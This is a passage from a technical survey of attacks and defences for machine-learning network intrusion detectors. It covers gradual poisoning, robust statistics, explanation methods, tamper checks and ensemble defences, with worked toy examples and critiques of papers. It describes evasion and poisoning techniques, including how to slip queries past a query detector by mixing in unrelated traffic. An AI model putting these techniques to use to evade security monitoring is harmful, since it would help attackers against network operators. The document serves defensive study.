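Rubinstein and colleagues included an attacker who knows future traffic to find the limits of the method, though they consider this case unrealistic. The gradual attack, which they call Boiling Frog, is the most worrying for an operator because each retraining makes the next round of chaff look more normal. Removing flagged traffic from the training data barely slowed the attack. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month the rejection rate had dropped to the same level.

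The Boiling Frog figures come from simulated traffic whose normal pattern stayed the same from week to week. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data but found that it changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker.

The toy autoencoder shows what limits this kind of attack. Suppose its operator retrains it each week on all flows that raised no alert, and the model fills in the average packet rate of those flows. At a threshold of 0.11, it catches the slower attack, (0.40, 0.60, 0.60). The attacker then sends harmless flows with equal duration and bytes and a packet rate of 0.59, which have an error just below the threshold. If these make up 30% of the training data, the filled-in value rises from 0.40 to 0.457. The next week, the attacker can send flows with a rate of 0.647, and at the same 30% share the value rises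 to 0.474. The slower attack now has an error of 0.109 and raises no alert.

An attacker who supplied only 10% of the training data would never succeed, because ordinary traffic keeps pulling the average back and the filled-in value levels off at about 0.42. Supplying 30% of the example network's traffic would take more than 400,000 extra flows a day, which someone might well notice. A model trained on a single device or link is much easier to shift because it learns from less traffic.

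### Detectors that are harder to poison

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't move. It is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by a constant. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median distance is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to 13.7, while the median distance stays at 1. The defence also uses medians to set the alert threshold.

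They report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and that it performed about as well as the original on clean data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that a simpler remedy, increasing the number of principal components, did not protect the detector. Medians resist distortion only while the contaminated readings are a minority.

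More recent evidence suggests that some detectors are hard to poison gradually. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines autoencoders that keep learning from the signals of industrial control systems, such as sensor readings in a water plant. The attacker feeds the detector a series of signals that move in small steps from the normal pattern to the planned attack. This worked for small attacks, but larger ones always set off an alert, either on the poisoned signal or on a clean sample kept for validation.

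The attack was harder still against detectors that examine many short, overlapping stretches of the signal. At one of the tested positions in a synthetic wave, neither of the paper's two poisoning algorithms could make the detector accept any significant attack. This is probably because each poisoned reading appears in several stretches, all of which have to look normal. Industrial signals are also far more regular than office traffic, so on an ordinary network, a threshold loose enough to accept normal variation would allow larger poisoning steps.

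### Safeguards and what they cost

An operator can filter suspicious records out of the training data, as the Abilene detector did. Filters stop careless poisoning, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes three attacks that bypass many common filters, including anomaly-based ones. A filter also tends to discard unusual but harmless traffic, which the detector needs to train on to adapt.

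Practical advice therefore focuses more on controlling updates. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends starting from a period known to be clean, changing the model gradually and keeping old versions so the operator can restore one. It also suggests freezing updates when traffic drifts abnormally and requiring an analyst to approve any large change.

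One of its suggested alarms is a shift of more than 20% in an important feature. Whether this would catch a Boiling Frog attack depends on which earlier traffic the operator uses for comparison. If traffic on a link grows by 5% a week, a comparison with the previous week will never trigger the alarm. A comparison with the original baseline will trigger it in the fourth week, when total growth reaches 22%. In Rubinstein and colleagues' simulation, the detector was already missing half of all floods after three weeks. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but ordinary growth would also trigger it more often.

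Delaying updates gives analysts time to find an intrusion and remove its traffic before the detector learns from it. However, a month's delay means a month of false alarms from any new software. It also gives an attacker longer to study an unchanged model, which loses some of the benefit that elShehaby and Matrawy measured. An operator worried mainly about gradient attacks would update often, while one worried about poisoning would wait.

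Human labels are the most reliable protection against retraining a detector on its own mistakes, but analysts can label only a tiny fraction of traffic. At one minute per flow, labelling 1,000 random flows would take more than 16 hours, and on the example network such a sample would have only a one-in-ten chance of containing any attack. Having analysts label the flows that the detector classifies with the least confidence is more efficient, but it misses evasions that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence, such as the attack sent at half speed.

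A held-out test set lets the operator compare each new model with the old one before putting it into service. The set needs clean traffic that the attacker couldn't have influenced, along with known attacks and altered versions of them. The set also goes out of date. After a year, a good new model may do worse on it only because normal traffic has changed, so someone has to replace the old flows without letting poisoned ones in.

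The comparison should cover each class of attack separately. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026), one detector confused password attacks with SQL injections, and after adversarial retraining many of these errors went in the opposite direction. The new pattern would mislead an analyst who had learned the old one. Another detector's results for each class barely changed after retraining, yet it was still not robust enough in a more advanced test. After an update, the operator therefore has to attack the new model as well as check it on clean traffic. An attack designed for the old model may understate how vulnerable the new one is.

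## What each defence can explain to an analyst

An analyst who has to act on an alert needs more than a class and a score, and may ask why the detector flagged the flow, whether someone altered it, and why the defence should be trusted. A list of the features that raised the score explains the alert but doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the flow. A tamper check may detect the alteration without showing what the attacker was doing. Analysts need test results from many flows to decide whether to rely on either.

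*Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) reports that security practitioners hesitate to deploy deep-learning detectors because nobody can see how or why the models produce their outputs.

### Shapley values on the linear detector

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most popular ways to explain a single decision. It divides the difference between a flow's score and the average score among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Mane and Rao (2021), in *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, applied SHAP and four other explanation methods to a neural network on NSL-KDD.

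The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of the other features, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the flow's own values and the rest take values from typical traffic. The fraction weights the sets so that every order of adding the features counts equally. With 78 features there are 2⁷⁷ sets for each feature, so software estimates the sum from a sample or uses a faster method designed for the type of model.

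For a linear model the order makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Suppose the average flow has duration 0.40, bytes 0.50 and packet rate 0.50. The linear detector gives it a score of −0.80, and the contributions below add up to each flow's distance from that score.

| Flow | Duration | Bytes | Packet rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
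| Original attack | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.90 | 0.40 |
| Attack lasting a third longer | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Attack at half speed | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −1.40 |

The explanation of the original attack is useful because an analyst can see that the packet rate caused the alert. The explanation in the last row is just as accurate, but the decision it explains is wrong. The detector passed the attack because it was long and slow, which sounds harmless. In practice, no analyst would see that row, because a flow that evades the detector raises no alert.

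The contributions also depend on the traffic used for comparison. On a network where the average flow is (0.50, 0.50, 0.80), the original attack gets +0.40 for duration, +0.10 for bytes and nothing for packet rate. The detector, flow and score are the same, but the main reason for the alert has changed. An operator who moves a detector to another network therefore also has to replace the comparison traffic.

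### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training gives the analyst no extra evidence about an individual flow. The model still produces a score, which the analyst explains with the same tools as before. The training can change which features the model relies on, but explanations of individual alerts may not reveal that.

One training step raised the original attack's score from 0.40 to 0.94. With the first set of averages, its feature contributions become +0.19, +0.11 and +0.96, almost the same as in the table. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase comes from the score of the average flow, which rose from −0.80 to −0.32 and is not attributed to any feature. An analyst comparing the explanations before and after the update would hardly notice that the detector had become harder to evade or more likely to flag harmless flows.

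Averages over many flows are more informative. An operator can average the size of each feature's contribution before and after adversarial training. A shift away from features that an attacker can easily change would be some evidence that the training worked as intended. The same averages could help explain why the random forest tested by Raj and colleagues performed so badly under tiny changes. If the timestamp and flow ID contributed heavily, the forest had probably learned when the attacks ran.

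Explanations can also be used in training. In *Study on Adversarial Attacks Techniques, Learning Methods and Countermeasures*, Bouaziz, Nguyen and colleagues describe a method by Malik and colleagues that generates altered traffic with a generative adversarial network, explains the detector's decisions and uses those explanations to retrain the detector. Bouaziz and colleagues give no measurements of how much the explanations add.

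### Why a flow is not normal

An autoencoder's errors give the operator a rough explanation by showing which features it reconstructed badly. For the original attack, packet rate accounts for 78% of the toy autoencoder's squared error.

However, these errors can point to the wrong feature. The toy model rebuilds a flow of (0.80, 0.40, 0.40) as (0.60, 0.60, 0.40), so duration and bytes are each off by 0.20. The duration is unusually long and the byte count is ordinary, but the model links the two features, so the error is spread over both.

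Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, start from a different question. A detector trained only on normal traffic has learned nothing about attacks, so they don't ask why it classed a flow as an attack. They ask why it didn't accept the flow as normal. Their method looks for a reference x\* close to the flagged record x that the detector would accept:

minimise ‖x\* − x‖₂ + λ‖x\* − x‖₀, subject to error(x\*) < threshold

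The first term is the ordinary distance between the two records. The second counts how many features differ, and λ sets how strongly the search favours changing few features. The search starts near the flagged record and takes a step towards an acceptable one. It then keeps the change to the most influential feature, resets the others to their original values, and repeats. The features that still differ at the end are the explanation.

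With a threshold of 0.15, the toy autoencoder would have accepted the original attack flow if its packet rate had been just under 0.55 instead of 0.80. At the stricter threshold of 0.11, no change to a single feature would make the model accept the flow, so the explanation has to include two features.

An explanation showing the smallest change that would make the detector accept a flow is easier to act on than a list of errors, but an attacker could use it to evade the detector. An operator should therefore guard these explanations as carefully as the model.

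Han and colleagues built versions of their explanation method for Kitsune and for two detectors that read system logs and login records. In their comparison, LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, failed on stability, speed and robustness to attack. A second component stores explanations and experts' feedback in a small finite-state machine, which operators can read and edit more easily than a neural network. Use cases in the paper include diagnosing mistakes and reducing false alarms.

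### Explaining decisions that depend on earlier traffic

Kitsune scores a packet partly by what came before it, so an explanation based on one row of features leaves out some of the cause. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *xNIDS*, handle this in four steps:

1. Find a short stretch of recent traffic that reproduces the detector's score to within 0.01, and drop any hosts or protocols that make no difference.
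2. Create many varied copies of this traffic, drawing more heavily on the latest packets, and run the detector on them.
3. Fit a simple linear model to the resulting scores, with a penalty that removes whole groups of related features as well as single ones.
4. Turn the remaining features into a firewall rule that covers one flow, one host or several hosts.

The explanations were tested on records that a detector had flagged, by setting the highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how quickly detection fell. For benign records, the features were instead given values from the nearest anomaly. If an explanation has found the features that matter, detection should drop after a few changes. The table shows the area under the curve of detection against the number of features changed, where lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the score back through the network layer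 by layer.

| Detector | xNIDS | LRP | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.316 | 0.409 | 0.509 | 0.643 |
| ODDS | 0.325 | 0.427 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| RNN-IDS | 0.430 | 0.507 | 0.770 | 0.593 |
| AE-IDS | 0.331 | 0.438 | 0.521 | 0.593 |

xNIDS did best on all four detectors, and LRP was second each time, ahead of two further methods not shown. The lead is consistent, but setting features to zero can produce traffic that could not exist, such as packets with a count but no length. The test therefore measures partly how the detectors behave on impossible inputs.

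It also measures only whether the explanation matches the detector. A faithful explanation of a false alarm correctly lists the features that caused the error, but does not show that the flow was harmless. This matters more when explanations become rules. In one of the paper's examples, the system drops all traffic from an address for 600 seconds. Operators can exempt critical services and choose how aggressively to block, but an automatic rule still repeats the detector's mistakes. An attacker who forges a sender's address might get a legitimate machine blocked.

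Better explanation methods can't supply information that the detector never received. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts from a system that records what programs do on a computer. In its example, a web server started a command shell, which it had never done before, and the shell then read the password file and connected to an outside address. An analyst can recognise an intrusion from those events. An alert that reads "Packet rate 0.80, expected 0.40" is as precise, but either a scan or a software update could have caused it.

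### Cleaned records and noisy votes

With an input transformation, the operator can show an analyst the flow before and after cleaning, but the difference between them may not show what the attacker changed. For example, FGSM turned the original attack into (0.40, 0.50, 0.70), raising duration from 0.30 to 0.40 among other changes. Rounding to multiples of 0.25 then gives (0.50, 0.50, 0.75), which raises duration again. An analyst who assumed that rounding had undone the attacker's change would wrongly conclude that the attacker had shortened the flow.

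The detector's decision also applies to the cleaned record rather than the original flow. A SHAP explanation of the rounded flow would describe a duration of 0.50, and an analyst wouldn't find that connection in the traffic logs. Diffusion purification uses random noise, so it can produce a different cleaned record each time. An analyst would need to see how much the cleaned record varies over several runs, along with the flow as the sensor recorded it.

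Randomised smoothing can report what share of the noisy copies got each label. For the original attack with σ = 0.25, that would be "about 67% of copies classed as an attack". This shows the analyst roughly how close the decision was, but not why it was made. The certified radius is more relevant to whether the defence deserves trust, provided the analyst knows that wrong labels also have a certified radius.

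### Detecting tampering from explanations

An altered attack may get the label "benign" for unusual reasons, so researchers have tried using explanations to detect tampering. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, calculated SHAP values for the neurons in an image classifier's second-to-last layer. On CIFAR-10 this gave 640 values per image, one for each of 64 neurons paired with each of ten classes. They then trained a second network to use these values to tell altered images from unaltered ones.

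The ROC AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. With one attack at a time left out of the training data, it was 0.965 and 0.973 respectively. But each combination of an algorithm and a distance measure counted as a separate attack, so a detector tested on an "unknown" version of PGD could have trained on PGD with a different distance measure. This makes the test easier than it sounds.

Fidel and colleagues left attacks designed to evade their detector to future work, noting that such attacks are hard to build because SHAP values are not differentiable. Attackers have already got around non-differentiability in rounding defences, so it is a weak reason to expect the detector to withstand these attacks.

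In *Gradient Similarity* (2018), Dhaliwal and Shintre compared inputs with training examples instead of explaining them by features. For each input they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which is the direction in which training on that input would push the model. They then measured the angle between this gradient and those of training examples:

similarity = cos(angle between ∇_θ L(new input) and ∇_θ L(training example))

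One approach measures the similarity between an input and each training example by approximating influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects a particular prediction. Unaltered inputs usually had at least one training example with a similarity close to 1, while altered inputs tended to have lower maximum values. In principle, the approach could show an analyst the training examples most similar to a suspicious input by this measure.

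The table gives the ROC AUC for telling altered inputs from unaltered ones, in per cent. CIFAR2 consists of two classes from CIFAR-10.

| Data | Attacker unaware of the check | Attacker aware of the check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.6–100 | 87–96 |
| CIFAR2 photographs | 99–100 | 50–59 |
| Android malware | 100 | No figure given |

The check was little better than guessing on photographs once the attacker knew about it. The paper's abstract includes the white-box result on digits but not this one. The attacker sometimes had to make larger changes to succeed. The average distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR2 rose from 2.0 to at least 4.5, though for FGSM it rose only from 5.4 to 5.6.

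Neither experiment used network flows, and explanations of flow features may contain less evidence of tampering. In the linear detector, a SHAP value is the feature's value shifted and multiplied by a constant, so a tamper check based on SHAP values has no information beyond the flow itself. For example, the altered attack (0.40, 0.50, 0.70) has SHAP values of 0, 0 and +0.60, while an ordinary benign flow with a packet rate of 0.65 has 0, 0 and +0.45.

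LIME explains a decision by making slightly changed copies of a network flow, running the model on them and fitting a linear model to the results. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) measured how highly LIME ranked a feature that an attack had altered. LIME ranked it first in 6.4% of cases. A version that kept the copies within the rules of network protocols ranked it first in 15.2% of cases and in the top three in 38.4%. Even with that version, an analyst who trusted the top-ranked feature would usually look at the wrong one.

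Computing time is another obstacle. The protocol-aware version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation. On the example network, explaining all 10,098 daily alerts would take under five hours. A tamper check also has to cover the flows the detector passed, and a million explanations at that speed would take about 20 days. The fastest protocol-aware method, based on DeepLIFT, takes 6.7 milliseconds per explanation and would finish a million in about two hours.

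### Unstable and manipulated explanations

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested explanations on four intrusion datasets and found that the results depended heavily on the explanation method. For the same neural network on NSL-KDD, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Analysts using different tools could therefore get very different accounts of the same alerts. Across all pairs of models and explanation methods, the average correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, although part of that disagreement reflects real differences between the models.

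They attribute some of the trouble to what they call domain blindness. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial flows, some of which break the rules of network traffic, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags set. The model's behaviour on these invalid flows has no bearing on real traffic, but it still affects the explanation, so two detectors that behave identically on every valid flow can get different explanations. They prove that this cannot happen if the method queries only valid flows.

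Their evidence about repeatability is harder to interpret. In six of twelve settings, standard LIME listed the same top features in every run. With the protocol-aware version, the average overlap between runs was 0.575. They interpret this as variability that the standard method had hidden, but the new version also samples differently and may be noisier. A fixed random seed would also make standard LIME's lists identical, and the paper doesn't report its seeds.

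Attacks change a detector's explanations as well as its labels. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered flows with FGSM, repaired them to obey protocol rules, and compared the explanations before and after. Averaged over the attack budgets, the most stable method had a similarity of only 0.452, where 1 means the explanation stayed the same. Some change is expected because the flow itself has changed, but an analyst can't assume that an altered attack will show the usual signs.

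An attacker can also change the explanation without suppressing the alert. In the linear example, suppose the attacker merges some packets and pads the rest, so that the original attack becomes (0.30, 1.00, 0.60). Its score is 0.20, so the detector still flags it. But bytes now contribute +0.50, packet rate +0.30 and duration +0.20. The alert now points to a large transfer instead of a high packet rate, and a busy analyst may dismiss it as a backup.

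Whoever builds the detector has even more power over its explanations. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be built to detect the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use and give misleading outputs for them. A vendor could, for example, sell a detector that classifies real traffic by source address but artificial flows by packet rate alone. An outsider who can only alter traffic can't do this, so it matters more for an operator's trust in a supplier than for ordinary evasion.

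Explanations can also help outsiders evade a detector. *Adversarial Explainability* (2023) used SHAP values to choose which feature to alter to evade a botnet detector. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because hiding explanations from everyone would also make it harder for defenders to diagnose attacks. The operator of an intrusion detector can ease this trade-off by showing explanations to analysts without publishing them. The danger is greater if the detector is a product that anyone can buy and examine.

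### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still be useless to an analyst. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite studies of security practitioners which found that explanations must support verification and investigation to be useful in practice. They did not measure support for either in their own experiments, and they say that any benefit to analysts must be tested separately with people.

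Recent systems aim more directly at the analyst. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework that matches its explanations to what analysts already know about attacks. *PROVEX* shows its results as a highlighted graph and a text summary. The evidence that this helps is a case study of one attack and feedback from peers, who found that the explanation picked out the abnormal steps in a dense graph. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that analysts decide faster or make fewer mistakes.

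*ContextBuddy* (2025) measured people's decisions. The system learns which background information analysts consult when they investigate alerts, and suggests it to others with an explanation. In a user study, a single suggestion raised participants' accuracy in classifying alerts by 21.1% and cut the time they took by 24%. The participants were not security analysts, and beginners may gain more from such help than experienced analysts, who may already check the same information.

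The study also tested suggestions of context, so its gains are weak evidence about lists of feature contributions. A useful trial of such lists would give working analysts a mix of real attacks, false alarms and altered attacks, with explanations for only half of the cases. It should count wrong decisions as well as measure time, because a convincing explanation of a false alarm could make an analyst faster but less accurate.

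## The defences measured side by side and in combination

Merzouk and colleagues' purifier kept a classifier 78% accurate under FGSM, and Dyrmishi and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors caught every altered botnet flow. These two results can't be compared because the experiments used different traffic, attackers and metrics. A few studies test several defences under the same attacks, and some also combine them.

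### Why percentages from different papers can't be ranked

A detector that misses 25% of altered attacks and gives false alarms on 1% of benign flows would have an attack success rate of 25% on any test set, but its accuracy would depend on how common attacks are. Its accuracy would be 86% if attacks made up 55% of the flows, as in UNSW-NB15, 95% if they made up 18%, and 99% on the network with 100 attacks among a million flows.

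Perturbation budgets are no easier to compare. Raj and colleagues tested budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 standard deviations, while other researchers scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If packet lengths run from 40 to 1,500 bytes with a standard deviation of 200 bytes, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 20 bytes under the first method and 146 bytes under the second. Neither method's budget converts into a limit on decoy packets or delay, such as the one Han and colleagues set.

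The papers also differ in how much the attacker knows and in the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because any detector can miss fewer attacks by flagging more traffic.

### Three defences under the same eight attacks

The broadest shared test is in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, by Huda Ali Alatawi. It uses 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, a NetFlow collection that merges several older datasets and covers twenty kinds of attack. About 82% of the flows are normal.

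Alatawi trained a small neural network as the attacker's substitute model and altered malicious flows with eight attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, ZOO, HopSkipJump and two versions of Carlini-Wagner. Fifteen detectors, including the substitute itself, then classified the altered flows. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 0.56. (The abstract gives 0.41, but the recall figures in the paper's tables also imply 0.56.)

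The test compared three defences. Plain ensembles combined nine of the undefended models, either by voting or with a further model trained on their outputs. Adversarial training retrained each model separately on original and altered flows. The third defence was an ensemble of adversarially trained models. The table gives attack success rates. The infinity sign marks the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the largest change to any feature.

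| Defence | Average | PGD | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner (∞) | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensembles | 0.52–0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.09 | Not stated |
| Adversarial training | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Plain ensembles were no better than single models on average, because voting helped against Carlini-Wagner but hurt against PGD and FGSM. PGD and FGSM fooled most of the models, so they fooled the ensembles nearly every time. Most models withstood this version of Carlini-Wagner and outvoted the few that didn't. Adversarial training had the opposite effect. It stopped PGD and FGSM almost completely but left the detectors much more vulnerable to Carlini-Wagner than plain voting did.

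The retrained models learned a separate "adversarial" label for altered flows, as in Detect & Reject. The experiment therefore measures adversarial training and tamper detection together, and can't show how much each contributed.

The training and test data contain the same eight attacks, generated on the same substitute network with the same settings. Alatawi trained another classifier to identify which algorithm had altered each flow, and it was right 97% of the time. Each algorithm evidently leaves a recognisable mark, which the defended detectors could learn without becoming robust to other attacks. The attacks changed only features. They also never targeted the retrained models, so an attacker who knows the defence might do much better.

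### How much the ensemble adds

The fall from 0.25 to 0.03 overstates the benefit of combining models, because the 0.25 is an average over all the retrained models, while the 0.03 comes from an ensemble built on the best of them, LightGBM. LightGBM itself combines many decision trees.

The retrained LightGBM already scored 0.95 on the paper's Robustness Index, which is the average of balanced accuracy (the average detection rate across the classes), F1 averaged over the classes, and one minus the attack success rate. Its attack success rate was therefore at most about 0.17, even if the other two numbers were perfect. Choosing the best model therefore accounts for at least a third of the fall and possibly most of it.

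LightGBM was also the hardest model to evade before any defence, with an attack success rate of about 0.25, judging by its recall. But its balanced accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 6% of benign flows. The random forest had an attack success rate of about 0.71 but flagged at most 1% of benign flows. On the network with a million flows a day, that is about 60,000 false alerts for LightGBM and at most 10,000 for the random forest. Raising more alerts may explain some of LightGBM's resistance, but it can't explain all of it, because a small neural network let through only about 32% of the altered flows with a false-alarm rate near 1%.

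Alatawi reports no false-alarm rate for the defended detectors. The final ensemble's averages of 0.98 are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to somewhere between 2% and 3%. An operator would need a more precise figure, since a 2% rate means 20,000 false alerts a day.

### Voting, adversarial training and query detection

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2022) studied an attacker who learns from the real detector's yes-or-no answers, unlike a transfer attacker, who never has to contact it. They trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and ran five query-based attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks could change 22 of the 65 features, each by up to 20% of its value. The paper calls these features time-based, although some are byte and packet counts.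 The best attacks evaded a network 35.7% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then added three defences:

1. Voting. The system accepts a flow as benign only if all three networks do, so the attacker has to fool every one of them.
2. Ensemble adversarial training. The researchers made about 3.5 million altered examples with white-box attacks on all three networks, and retrained each network on them.
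3. Query detection. A separate network reduces each flow to three numbers, placing similar flows close together. The system keeps the last 500 flows from each address. If a new flow is too close, on average, to its 200 nearest neighbours among them, the system treats the address as an attacker probing the detector and can block it.

The table shows results for separating attacks from benign traffic, averaged over the five attacks. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall and exclude any false alarms from query detection.

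| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of the three networks) | 26.9% | 0.6% |
| Voting | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| Voting and adversarial training | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| All three | 4.6% | 1.1% |

Voting more than halved the evasion rate and added few false alarms. It did better here than in Alatawi's test, probably because a majority vote fails once an attack fools most members, while this rule needs only one network to flag the attack.

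Adding adversarial training to the vote raised the false-alarm rate without reducing evasion, and one of the attacks became more successful. When the networks also had to name the type of attack, adversarial training slightly lowered the average success rate against the vote, from 13.4% to 10.6%. The paper's text makes the training look much more effective by stating that the average success rate across the networks and the ensemble dropped to 6.70% and 5.78% in the two tasks. The paper's charts show that the rate dropped *by* those amounts, to about 13% and 17%.

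### What the remaining evasions were

Most of the attacks that got past all three defences needed only one query, which means the detector had missed the flow before anyone altered it. Nearly all of these were infiltration, in which an intruder works from inside the network. Infiltration made up 10.4% of the sample, and about 56% of it got through, or 5.8% of all flows. This matches the share that still got through with four of the five attack methods. The defences had therefore stopped almost all the evasion that depended on altering flows, at least by these five methods. The original 35.7% also includes infiltration flows that needed no alteration.

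Zhang and colleagues removed three timing features before training because the alterations might affect them. When they restored one of these, the total time between packets coming from the other machine, the detection rate for infiltration rose to over 97%. For this class of attack, the choice of features mattered more than any of the three defences.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure on CICIDS2017. Attack success rates fell to zero for every class except infiltration, where four of the five attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time. The ensemble's precision rose from 0.963 to 0.984 after adversarial training, so the training doesn't always add false alarms as it did on the other dataset. The researchers retrained the models for this test, so it shows that the method can be repeated but not that a defended detector keeps working on a new computer network.

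### Ways around query detection

Adding query detection to the other two defences cut the evasion rate from 12.0% to 4.6%, but it works only against attackers who query the detector repeatedly from one address. Four of the five attacks triggered it at their 201st query, the earliest point at which 200 neighbours exist, so an attacker's first 200 queries go undetected. The most efficient attack needed about 357 queries on average, so the margin isn't large.

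An attacker with a botnet could spread the queries over many addresses. An attacker with a single address could mix them with unrelated traffic. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and made the detector's memory larger than 200 flows. But if fewer than 40% of the last 500 flows are queries, the detector can't find 200 close neighbours, so about three unrelated flows for every two queries would be enough to evade it. A transfer attack needs no queries, so the defence would not have helped in Alatawi's test.

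The reported false-alarm rate of zero also needs checking on a live network, because it comes from streams that the researchers simulated with their training data. Many real devices send almost identical flows all day, and a surveillance camera that contacts the same server every minute could look very much like an attacker making small adjustments.

### AMDS

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine an ensemble with a tamper check that weighs several warning signs. Their system works in stages:

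1. Six models, ranging from a decision tree to a neural network, classify the flow. If they are confident and largely agree, the system accepts their answer immediately.
2. Otherwise, it calculates a suspicion score from three signals: how uncertain the combined prediction is, how much the models disagree, and how far the flow lies from average benign traffic.
3. It guesses the kind of alteration from the third signal. A flow far from benign traffic counts as a "distribution shift", and any other as a gradient attack. The system then recalculates the score with weights learned for that kind.
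4. If the new score passes a threshold, the system marks the flow as altered. It then classifies the flow again, giving more weight to the models that did best against that kind of attack.

The score is

suspicion = α × uncertainty + β × disagreement + γ × distance

For gradient attacks, the weights are 0.294, 0.452 and 0.253, with disagreement weighted most heavily. For distribution shifts, they are 0.443, 0.187 and 0.370. Learning the weights requires examples of both gradient attacks and distribution shifts.

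The test used the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, with a perturbation budget of 0.02 for most of the gradient attacks. The two distribution shifts were Injection, which adds a little random noise to every feature, and Morphing, which raises every feature by 0.05 standard deviations. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Test flows | Plain ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
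| Unaltered | 98.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| Five gradient attacks | 92.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Injection | 54.5 | 53.4 | 83.8 |
| Morphing | 49.1 | 48.9 | 55.2 |
| All seven attacks | 80.9 | 80.3 | 84.8 |

The overall gain from AMDS comes entirely from the Injection attack. Across the other six attacks, AMDS is slightly less accurate than the plain ensemble. Injection is also an odd attack to build a defence around, because its random noise isn't designed to evade detection, and AMDS had learned its weights from examples of the same noise. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS brought no gain, with 52.7% accuracy against 52.9% for the plain ensemble.

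The unaltered flows matter more to an operator. If they were all benign, as the description of the test set suggests, AMDS has a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, compared with 1.7% for the plain ensemble. The difference would add 20,000 false alerts a day on the example network.

### The adaptive test of AMDS

Olukola and Rahimi tested AMDS against an attacker who knows the whole system and tries to lower the suspicion score while keeping the input misclassified. AMDS was 94.4% accurate under the stronger of two such attacks, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. But the plain ensemble was 95.8% accurate under the same attack, and ordinary PGD did slightly more damage to AMDS than the adaptive attack did.

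Neither adaptive attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacker's goals may conflict, since a flow has to look certain, undisputed and normal while still getting the wrong label. By the standard that researchers now apply to image defences, however, a weak search is the more likely explanation for the lack of progress. Olukola and Rahimi also say that testing two attacks doesn't guarantee robustness.

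The tamper check also flagged only 2.4% of flows altered with FGSM, 1.8% with the main version of PGD and 14.0% with another version. These rates are hard to reconcile with its ROC AUC of about 0.94 for FGSM and a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms. The likely explanation is that the first stage cleared 76.5% of flows before the system calculated a tamper score. If an altered attack makes all six models confidently give the same wrong answer, the first stage clears it without a tamper check.

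This shortcut is supposed to save computation, but it made the system slower. Each flow took 0.20 milliseconds with it and 0.16 without.

### The missing three-way comparison

A literature search found no study that tests adversarial training, anomaly detection and input transformation on the same traffic. The closest is *RobEns*, which tests adversarial training and feature squeezing on intrusion detectors, separately and together, against four attacks. Its version of squeezing reduces the precision of each feature and compares the result with the original, so it also partly checks for tampering.

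Squeezing raised accuracy under attack by 5% to 80%. It worked best against ZOO and HopSkipJump, which query the detector, and helped only slightly against transfer attacks built on a substitute model. Rounding could explain this pattern, because it hides the small changes in output that query attacks rely on. If so, the improvement may be a form of gradient masking, and an attacker could get around it by taking larger steps or using a substitute model.

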